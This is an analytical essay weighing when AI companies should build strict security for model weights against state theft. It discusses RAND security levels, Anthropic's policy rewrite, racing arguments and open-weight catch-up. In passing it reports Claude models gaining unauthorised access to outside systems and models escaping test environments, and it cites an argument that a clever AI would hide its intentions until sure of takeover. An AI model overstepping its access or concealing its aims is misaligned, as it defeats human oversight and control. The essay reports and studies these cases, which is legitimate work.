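| One tenth of the leader's | 80 months | 10 months | 22 months | 13 months |
| One fifth | 40 months | 5 months | 17 months | 8 months |
| One half | 16 months | 2 months | 14 months | 5 months |
| Equal | 8 months | 1 month | 13 months | 4 months |

With half the leader's computing power, the rival needs eight months for each step, and the leader fears the rival could finish in two months. Secure weights would give the leader 14 months. The gain is 12 months in every row, however much computing power the rival has, because that is how long the rival needs to build the first model itself. The post uses the five-month figure both for a single step and for the whole path. If the figure applies to a single step, the leader has ten months after a theft and 22 without one, so the gain is still 12 months.

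The result therefore depends on the catch-up time. If it is 12 months, the leader can finish both steps before the rival has matched the first model, but if it is three months, secure weights give a leader with a strong rival very little time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models when it came out in 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that gap applied here, security would gain the leader a few months rather than a year or more.

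DeepSeek estimated this figure itself, presumably by comparing released models. The leader's internal research model could be further ahead, and its lead would grow if it accelerated research. But the gap could close faster than tlevin assumes if the rival steals the leader's training techniques. Securing only the weights might then gain much less than 12 months.

How much the leader needs the extra time depends on the rival's computing power and on how pessimistically the leader plans. The leader's best guess is that a rival with a fifth of its computing power would need 40 months to finish after a theft, so the leader could spend 32 months on caution and still finish first. It would have eight months to spare against a rival with half its computing power, and none against an equal. A theft by a well-equipped rival is therefore serious even without pessimistic assumptions, but a theft by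 a weaker one is worrying only if the leader plans pessimistically.

Those fears may be exaggerated. A rival with a fifth of the computing power could finish in five months only if it progressed several times faster than expected while the leader kept to its own expected pace. If the steps turned out to be easy for everybody, the leader would finish sooner too. The leader may still be afraid because it can't see what the rival is doing. Part of the danger in the example therefore comes from poor information, which security doesn't fix.

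Computing power may also matter less than the table assumes. Another participant in the thread expects that a model that can mostly automate research will find ways to train equally strong models with far less computing power. A shortage of chips would then slow a rival less, and a theft would be more dangerous. But tlevin accepts that theft matters less if getting from automated research to a global catastrophe takes an enormous amount of computing power. He also grants that more projects may be better than fewer if AI is unlikely to pursue harmful goals of its own and the larger danger is that people will use it to seize power.

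The leader also might not use the extra time carefully. tlevin worries more that the leader would try to grab power, especially if it were working in secret. He expects enormous public pressure for safety commitments if the world learns what is happening almost in real time.

### Theft followed by a race

The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that a lead may be less worth racing for if a rival can steal it. Replying to a similar suggestion in tlevin's thread, another participant says that extreme security will come eventually and the real question is when. On this view, governments will protect the most powerful models once they understand what is at stake, so weights that are easy to steal now won't necessarily stay that way.

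In the commenter's example of how this could go wrong, an AI company with weak security develops a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold. The company builds the model mainly for commercial reasons, so the risk of theft doesn't deter it. China steals the model immediately, and shortly afterwards the US government secures the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China now has a system that greatly accelerates its own research. To stay ahead, the United States races to build AI much smarter than humans.

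In this scenario, strict security arrives slightly too late to prevent the theft that matters most. It protects every later model, but the United States has lost the time China would have needed to develop such a system independently, which could be a year or more on tlevin's figures. The commenter thinks that if the company had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger negotiating position, and could probably have delayed the most powerful systems for longer. The commenter acknowledges that this depends on the US government being rational and having reasonably good aims.

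One could answer that a government that lacked strict security when it needed it would pause development to build it. The commenter doubts this, particularly if AI is advancing quickly. Even if the pause happened, it might come too early. It would be better to pause once a developer has AI powerful enough to transform society, presumably because that AI could help with safety research. A developer that has to pause earlier to build security may use up time that it will need more later.

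Someone else in the thread expects that, by default, nobody will achieve security against state attackers. Protecting weights from them would be unprecedented, particularly for models that need an internet connection or that thousands of people can access. If so, the deadline will pass with the weights still exposed. A developer that takes the danger seriously would then have to refrain from automating its research, or accept that a state may steal the model that does the research.

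## The view that strict security should be built early, whatever the order

Supporters of stepwise security and people who fear the theft of an automated researcher both make the need for strict security depend on what a model can do. Others think companies should start building it now, without waiting to learn which capability will arrive first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read early case for urgency in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Ladish (2024) also argued for urgency in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, drawing on his experience. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

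The argument has four steps:

1. Strict security takes years to build.
2. Nobody can predict that far ahead which dangerous capability will arrive first, or when.
3. A company can't reverse a theft.
4. Stolen weights may become more dangerous over time, as people learn to get more out of the same model.

If all this is true, a company that waits for clear evidence of danger will be years late and can't repair the loss, while a company that builds too early loses only money and research time. The argument depends most on the long lead time, because a company that could build strict security in a month could rely on its tests and wait.

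### How long each level takes

The most detailed estimate is for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, proposes 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's researchers adapted the controls from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and think a company could put them in place step by step within 6 to 12 months. Estimates for the higher levels are much rougher.

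| Level | Estimated lead time | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Most leading AI companies had reached SL2 by early 2024 | An informed guess by Ladish |
| SL3 | 6 to 12 months | RAND's 2026 report |
| SL4 | More than about two years for Anthropic | Karnofsky's judgement in early 2026 about state-backed attackers in general |
| SL5 | Up to five years for some of the necessary research and development | RAND's estimate, as Ladish reported it in 2024 |

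The SL4 figure is one person's view of one company, and Karnofsky did not separate SL4 from SL5. Ladish said he didn't know enough to judge whether the five-year figure was right, and hoped somebody would prove it wrong. That figure also covers only research, so a company might need more time to install what the researchers develop. On the other hand, it predates the first draft of an SL5 standard and the recent progress in using AI to find software flaws. "Several years" is a reasonable reading of this evidence, which doesn't support a number precise enough to plan around.

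### What takes the time

Some of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet. RAND's example is a version of the hardware security module, a chip that performs security operations separately from the rest of a machine. Many phones contain a similar chip, which an attacker can't get into even after taking over the phone's main system. Ladish thinks engineers could develop comparable devices to protect model weights. They would then have to manufacture the devices and install them in data centres.

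In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. He cites an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which warned that Chinese-made parts could contain back doors and that China's dominance of the hardware supply chain left companies without alternatives.

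Attackers can also steal secrets through suppliers. In Ladish's example, Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others. The US government had strong reason to protect the aircraft, having spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone.

AI companies also depend on outside software, some of it written by individual developers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is replacing some of this software with its own, and that its model Claude is speeding up the work. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that AI can shorten the lead time, although it's unclear from the total how many of the flaws were serious or how many remain. Replacement software is also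 risky because nobody outside the company has tried it, whereas thousands of users have already exposed many of the flaws in a popular public tool.

Isolating a network is difficult because people have to keep working on it. Researchers bring in data, run experiments and take out results, and each connection needs a safe replacement. One wrong setting can undo the isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after reaching the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Nobody stole any weights, but a thief could use the same kind of mistake.

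Arnold wants staff who work on high-risk models to have federal vetting and clearance, followed by continuous security training. Ladish points out that employment law limits what a company may ask job candidates, which is one reason he wants the government involved. Vetting also creates sensitive records that need protection. Chinese state hackers once stole 22 million US government personnel records, including background-check material that they could use for blackmail.

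Finally, a company has to find out whether its defences work. Companies normally hire specialists to try to break in, but Ladish thinks state attackers are much better than the best of these specialists. States can also do things hired testers can't, such as planting spies among the staff or threatening people. He doubts that a company could know it had reached SL5 without help from a government that carries out such operations itself.

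### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

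Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. Its August 2026 risk report, summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. These protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders, which leaves them slightly short of SL3, or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading developer can stop either kind of attacker.

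The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which, so outsiders can't judge how complete the protection is.

Progress has been slow by RAND's standards. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Almost three years later, the two best-known companies had still not clearly reached SL3, although RAND thinks the work takes a year at most. Ladish and the 2026 assessors may have judged the companies differently, so the comparison is loose. In May 2024 RAND also named several priority measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and running insider-threat programmes. It judged that companies could complete all of them within a year and that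 none was in wide use. The companies probably had time to reach SL3 and gave other work priority.

A company can therefore take much longer than the published lead time if its leaders don't treat security as urgent. The work may also grow while they wait. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, its attackers improve faster than its defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive each time it closes a legitimate route to a model's abilities.

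Anthropic has recently made security a higher priority. It has put off its next training run, now planned for January, has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and these clusters could become part of strict security. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema.

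### How far ahead anyone can see

The order of arrival is clearer now than it was in 2024. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that frontier models already posed very real cyber risks, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. Within three months OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the company's Critical threshold for cyber attack.

Some forecasts have also been fairly accurate. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes an early 2025 forecast that extended the trend in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. It predicted that the best scores would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at that point, and Anthropic later reported 93 percent for its Mythos model. The Forum concludes that recent models continued a long-term trend and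 were not a sudden jump. If progress is this regular, a company might be able to schedule its security work instead of starting everything at once.

The case for building early can still hold despite this objection, because it requires only that people can't foresee a dangerous capability as far ahead as strict security takes to build. The SWE-bench forecast was for about a year ahead, and strict security probably takes longer to build. The forecasters also predicted a test score, which is easier than predicting when a model will cross a threshold. OpenAI needed 25 days to be sure about Astra, a model it already had.

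Knowing that cyber capability came first also gives companies no reason to delay strict security. States want strong hacking tools, so they are likely to target models with this capability, and companies don't yet have the security to keep them out. The remaining uncertainty about biology and automated research affects how much worse this exposure will become.

Some supporters of building strict security early would still increase it in steps, but from a higher starting point. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that security increase with a model's risk, but that even the minimum be able to stop the attackers SL4 is meant for. The standard would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The order of capabilities could still determine when a company moves to SL5, but the company would need SL4 whatever the order. Arnold would put no requirements on low-risk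 models and demand something close to military security for high-risk ones. He would identify high-risk models partly by general traits such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, so regulators wouldn't have to wait for a model to show a particular skill with weapons.

### How lasting the damage is

A company can't recall stolen weights, but the thief's advantage from having them fades. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the usual gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months. On that estimate, a Chinese developer that steals a leading model gets something it could have matched within about a year. The lasting harm comes from what the thief might do in the meantime, such as break into important systems, improve a weapons programme, or train a successor that keeps it ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

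A company may never learn that its model weights have been stolen. Ladish compares leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets with publicly known attacks, and finds that most of the targets never became public. He said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen model weights. The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models, as ynet notes, but a successful secret operation would leave none. A company that waits for a confirmed theft before strengthening its security could therefore have its weights stolen several times before it acts.

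Encryption may not protect a copy permanently either. ProtoThema reports a concern that foreign intelligence services are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. This concern became more pressing in December 2026, when US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, though they said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Someone who copied encrypted weights today could presumably keep them until they could be decrypted, and later improvements in encryption would not protect that copy. The loss would matter only if no open-weight model had caught up by then.

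A stolen model may also become more dangerous, which would work against this fading, as people find better ways to prompt it, connect it to tools and retrain it. The security firm Aisle claimed in June 2026 that its AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If the company's claim about its own product is true, it suggests that good software around a model can partly make up for a weaker model.

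Anthropic's work against distillation provides better evidence. To test its defences, the company fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its production models. ai.rud.is reports that the defences clearly reduced the resulting gains in coding and cyber ability, while the results for biology were mixed. Undefended transcripts had therefore made the base models better at coding and cyber attack. Someone holding last year's stolen weights could try fine-tuning them on transcripts from this year's model.

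However, the same techniques also improve open-weight models. If the stolen model and open-weight models improve at the same rate, the stolen model becomes more dangerous, but the thief's advantage over someone using a free model does not grow. The argument is stronger for abilities that open-weight developers deliberately leave out or are slow to reach.

A shortage of chips limits what some thieves can do with a stolen model. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected Huawei's capacity problem to last at least three years. A company in that position would struggle to train a much better successor to a stolen model, but it could still run or fine-tune the stolen one. The shortage also makes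 stealing a model more tempting than training one.

### The cost to research

The most serious objection is that strict security slows down the people trying to make AI safe. Much of their work consists of experiments on the newest models, such as retraining a model to see whether its behaviour improves or trying to get harmful actions past the systems that monitor it. These experiments involve wide access to the models, which also makes the weights easy to steal.

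Under strict security, a researcher might wait for approval before running an experiment or using a new tool. Someone studying a model's internal workings might be unable to export the results, because a large file of internal measurements could reveal too much about the weights. Teams would share less with each other. Researchers would also have limited use of the newest models as assistants, and this restriction would hinder their work more as the models approached the researchers' own ability.

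The company's product work would slow down too, but safety research could be harmed more. A training run follows a plan and needs a limited number of people, whereas much safety research is exploratory and depends on many people trying things. Secrecy also hinders outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says they have not fully delivered it, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

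Slower work could also cause a company to lose its lead. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that strict security reduced its progress by a quarter while its rivals continued at full speed. It would lose three months of progress each year. Amodei says that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so a three-month lead over a domestic rival would be gone in one year. A lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers would last two to four years. Supporters of early security can reply that a theft would remove most of the lead immediately. This is a good reply about China, but it doesn't address the risk of falling behind a US competitor that has weaker security and no intention of stealing anything.

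Strict security is also expensive. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of the budget of an AI company or division. For a company with a hypothetical budget of $30 billion a year, that is $10 billion a year, so having SL5 three years too early would waste $30 billion. To justify that, the early start would have to reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 30 percentage points, or of a $1 trillion catastrophe by three. Someone who expects damage on the scale of COVID-19 could easily think that worthwhile, but someone who expects smaller losses would want better evidence that the danger was close.

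A company can avoid much of this burden by preparing early and imposing some restrictions later. It can design the hardware, find trustworthy suppliers and plan isolated data centres years before it moves its researchers onto them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a useful test for government measures on automated AI research. A measure should have small downsides, or clear benefits, even if the feared risk turns out to be unlikely. Early design work on security could pass this test, but moving all research onto an isolated network today probably would not.

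A company can also restrict only its most sensitive models, as Anthropic has begun to do with its new clusters, and leave older ones available for most safety research. However, the newest model may behave in ways that the older ones don't. Some of the delay may be acceptable for other reasons, though. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using newly trained models that advance its capabilities to help develop their successors, and Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Limited access would hold the company back less during such a wait, since it would already have agreed not to use the model for that work.

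Partial progress is useful too. Ladish thinks advanced states can break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive. An unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars to find, and each use risks exposing it so that the software's makers can fix it, so states have to choose their targets. Better security raises the cost of an attack and keeps out weaker attackers, even if the strongest could still succeed. The strongest states also have reasons to keep a stolen model away from terrorists and rivals.

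It is less clear who would make companies do this. A company that spends a third of its budget on security is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, and Ladish doubts that any company will reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies should be required to do much more, according to Free Press Journal. Arnold suggests that the government share the cost, so that companies see security as an investment and not only as a regulation. Ladish favours a partnership over handing the work to the state, because hackers have breached US agencies too and most of the best defensive engineers work at technology companies. He also worries about giving a government exclusive control over such a powerful technology.

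## The view that strict weight security should not be the priority

Some people accept that states may steal model weights but still don't think strict security should come first. Karnofsky doubts that a company could build it in time, and thinks the attempt can draw effort away from more useful work. Others argue that secure weights could encourage countries to race, or that open-weight models will soon give everyone the same abilities anyway.

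### Whether a company can do it in time

Karnofsky estimated that Anthropic would need more than two years to be able to keep out state-backed attackers, unless it all but stopped development. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the capabilities for which its policy required such protection within two years. If both judgements were right, Anthropic could soon have had to choose between stopping development and abandoning its policy.

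Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped alone would mostly help its rivals. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that too many AI companies don't believe in the risks, or may not care about them, and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance to win and to recruit. He therefore rejected the common view that all AI companies want to slow down but don't dare to. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he would expect AI progress to slow only slightly. He also thinks the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and a company that pauses early may lose that position. He allows that a pause could be right under different political conditions.

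Karnofsky also worries that while Anthropic was building limits on outgoing data under its old policy, it underinvested in the many small, dull improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks. He still thinks the limits were a reasonable bet. When staff turned to the stricter standard after ASL-3, they could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He concludes that a company works best towards a goal that is ambitious but achievable.

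The discovery later in 2026 of more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems suggests that Karnofsky was right that ordinary security work was being neglected. But that work also protects weights, since a company can't reach SL4 while its ordinary security is poor. His complaint is therefore a good reason to fix the basics first, but a weaker reason to give up on strict security afterwards.

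### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table shows how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, applies this division to model weights.

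| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Weight security Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
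| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, for now tested only on AI research | Complete experimental projects in extreme security, and log and analyse all critical AI development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Strict security now appears only among the measures that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The recommended level of security also depends on who is likely to attack. If several countries joined a credible safety regime, their developers would no longer have to guard their weights against one another and could plan for the strongest attackers outside the regime.

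A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together make training nine times more effective in a normal year, they would make it about 81 times more effective in a year at the doubled rate.

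The policy has a further threshold for sabotage by AI systems, but none for cyber attack. So the cyber ability of a model like OpenAI's Astra, which crossed that company's highest cyber threshold, would not by itself trigger a new level of weight security at Anthropic. Anthropic could still choose to add protection.

Anthropic has replaced its old promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. By April 2026, it had launched its experimental security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic also completed a goal on finding jailbreaks almost three months early, on 6 October. These results support Karnofsky's claim that companies meet achievable goals. They provide little evidence about preventing theft, though, because launching a research project doesn't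 secure anything and the jailbreak goal was about misuse through the online service.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether its protections meet the standards it recommends for the industry. An outside review is required only if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. A review would have helped readers of the August report, which had redacted caveats on weight security.

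Anthropic still promises to delay, but only if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The top US companies are often only a few months apart, so the promise may rarely apply.

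### Critics of the rewrite

Williams and Freund assess the policy fairly sympathetically in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. Instead of starting from a high standard that it could lower if competitors didn't match it, Anthropic now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

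Williams and Freund worry most that the change to Anthropic's framework makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would attract scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then carries on would attract less. They also expect some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that it could at least have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its roadmap goals. For security, such a commitment would let outsiders check that work was continuing even if nobody could say when it would succeed.

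They nonetheless prefer the new policy to promises that a company won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and its earlier policies contained an escape clause. People who had taken the promise as binding were angrier, and some no longer trust Anthropic's commitments. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the policy rewrite in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but none of them commits it to protecting its model weights from states.

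Anthropic's case for the change also has a gap. To show how hard the highest standards would be for a company to meet alone, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, and RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is infeasible. The case for dropping SL4 as a company commitment therefore rests on Karnofsky's estimate and on the disadvantages of falling behind. Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic is a reason to treat his estimate with caution, though it fits the slow progress that outsiders have reported.

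Williams and Freund add that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since pushed harder. According to Mathur, he proposed in an essay on 30 November that regulators be allowed to block the training or internal use of models with unacceptable risks. CyberScoop reports that he prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power for AI research, because pauses would give companies an incentive to develop safer technology. A pause that applied to every US company would answer much of Karnofsky's objection to stopping alone. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and a pause of several years would be much longer than the six-to-twelve-month lead Amodei thinks US models have.

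The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training by six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In February Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six weeks is too short to refute him, but it shows that a company in a close race will accept some delay for security before anything has gone wrong.

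### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Others argue, mainly in online discussions of AI safety, that secure weights could make a race between countries worse. If the losing country can steal the winner's model, it has less to fear from losing and the winner gains less, so better security raises the stakes for both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values winning at 100 and losing at minus 100, and that a sprint would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. If the weights are secure, the sprint is worth 20, a tenth of the 200-point difference between winning and losing. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the loser steals the winner's model and the two end up level, which both value at zero. The expected difference falls to 40 points, and the sprint is worth only 4. A country that values the extra danger of sprinting at minus 10 would sprint in the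 first case but not in the second.

Theft could also slow a race by showing each side what the other has. A government that thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is far ahead may speed up as a precaution. The rival notices and speeds up too, even if the two started out level and neither wanted to go faster. Similarly, knowing the size of each other's arsenals can help nuclear powers avoid a build-up.

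But a country that steals a model to inspect it can also use it to develop better ones, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any more of its own. Extra warheads are also nearly useless once a country has several thousand, while a country that stops improving its AI might give its rival a decisive advantage. So each side may hurry to build the next model even if both know they hold the same one.

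The victim of a theft may also not know it has happened, and even if it does, it can't tell how quickly the thief will make progress. In tlevin's example, the leader expects the thief to need 40 months but plans for five, so the theft makes the leader race harder.

Governments might be able to inspect each other's models without stealing them by giving each other limited online access. It would be difficult to prove that the service runs the strongest model and that nobody has weakened it for the inspection. One participant in these discussions, who rejects the racing argument, thinks a good enough system is possible with considerable effort, and that ordinary spying might provide enough information anyway. If so, countries could secure their weights and still know roughly how capable their rivals' models were.

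The argument's invented example also assumes that theft makes the two sides level, but a thief with far fewer chips would stay behind, so the leader would still have a lot to gain by sprinting. Anthropic claims that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without US chips. If so, theft by China does less damage than many people fear but also does less to discourage an American sprint. If stolen weights are enough to catch up, theft might discourage a sprint but would also put a second country in a position to build superintelligence.

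The companies' behaviour so far gives little support to the argument that better security would encourage racing. OpenAI and Anthropic compete intensely even though neither can reliably stop states from stealing its weights. But their motives are partly commercial, and governments might respond differently if they controlled the projects. The argument's proponents are unsure whether better security would make a race worse overall. Encouraging a race is a possible drawback of security, but the case that it outweighs the harm from theft is weak.

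### How quickly open-weight models catch up

If an open-weight model will soon have the same dangerous capability, securing a closed model's weights protects the public only until then. That delay has probably shortened. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's estimate in May 2026 was four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against assuming the same lag for other capabilities.

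In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading US models at lower cost, according to Quartz (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others then signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict such models, and Google and OpenAI added their names. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The industry is therefore unlikely to stop releasing powerful models unless a government forces it to.

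On these figures, a company that spends billions on security delays the spread of each new ability by perhaps half a year. A criminal who wants to hack companies can wait that long, so strict security does little to prevent such misuse permanently. SL3 is enough to keep most criminals out in the meantime.

The argument is much weaker for theft by states. A state may want the model for an operation it is planning now, or to speed up its own AI research, and half a year could matter a great deal. It might also steal a model the company uses only internally, which open-weight developers are further from matching. As the Institute's warning suggests, a short lag in hacking doesn't imply a short lag in weapons biology or automated research.

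The lag also depends partly on security. According to Anthropic, large-scale distillation brings China's best models to within a few months of America's, and many of the companies that do it publish their weights. If US companies stopped distillation but left their weights exposed, theft would become a more attractive way to catch up. The lag might grow if they also secured the weights. Today's lag is therefore not fixed, and it doesn't show that security achieves little.

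### Small attacks before large ones

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason to worry less about misuse. He is discussing whether to ban open-weight models, but his argument also applies to securing closed ones, since dangerous abilities can spread through either open release or theft.

Alexander argues that people resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, even excessively, after a first small one. He cites 9/11, COVID-19 and the AI attack on Hugging Face. He concludes that campaigners should save their political influence for dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He counts AI takeover among these because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. He excludes criminal hacking because he expects the early attacks to do billions of dollars of damage, leading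 governments to act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological terrorism is a harder case for his argument, but he points out that most people who have tried it were very bad at it. The attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero, and agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread well enough to kill on a huge scale. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax letter campaign that would have killed one person would kill two, and the government would panic and impose sweeping bans.

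He concedes a strong counterargument. Attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may try one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each took two months, and attempts came at random but averaged one every two years, the chance of at least one attempt in those 18 months would be about 53 percent. If each doubling took one month, the chance would be about 31 percent. These rates are invented, and the real chance of a useful warning would be lower, because an attempt might fail unnoticed or investigators might miss the role of AI.

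Alexander answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI tripled their frequency in the example, the chances would rise to about 89 and 68 percent. He also expects hacking alone to alarm governments enough to act. Events in 2026 partly support him. After a summer in which AI models escaped their test environments, a voter backlash against AI helped define the US midterm elections, according to CyberScoop. But Amodei was still asking for new legislation at the end of November, so public alarm doesn't quickly become law.

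A ban that follows a first attack would also come too late for weights that are already public. Özcan and colleagues worry that the world may notice a dangerous threshold only after an open-weight model has crossed it. If governments ban powerful open-weight models, as Alexander predicts, criminals and terrorists will have no free substitute for a closed model and will have more reason to steal one than they do today. That gives companies a reason to improve security.

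His reasoning is least reassuring when the thief is a state. A government that steals a model for espionage or weapons research will try to hide both the theft and its results, so there may be no small public attack to serve as a warning.

### Using the lag to adapt

If dangerous abilities will spread whatever companies do, society can use the time before then to prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued for using the delay this way. Alexander also counts on closed models giving the world about six months to see a danger and plan for it. Özcan and colleagues want governments to invest in monitoring and in society's ability to respond, and want rules that make each open release depend on evidence that it is safe.

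Adaptation is best suited to cyber attacks. A developer can give a new model to the people who maintain important software, who can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. The fixes work against every attacker, including a state that has stolen the weights, while weight security doesn't stop attackers who have their own model. But six months is a short time for hospitals, factories and small firms that update their systems slowly.

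Preparing for a biological attack usually takes longer. Governments have to stockpile protective equipment, improve outbreak detection and develop treatments, and they may not know which disease to expect. If open-weight models catch up within months, most of this work has to start before any model has the dangerous ability. Adaptation then has the same problem as strict security, since somebody must pay for it years ahead on uncertain evidence.

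Adaptation also depends on some weight security, because the preparation period ends immediately if a thief posts the model online. Even a criminal group or a disgruntled employee might do this. SL3 is designed to stop such people, so supporters of adaptation have good reason to want it everywhere. They have less reason to insist on SL4 or SL5 for this purpose, because a state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself.

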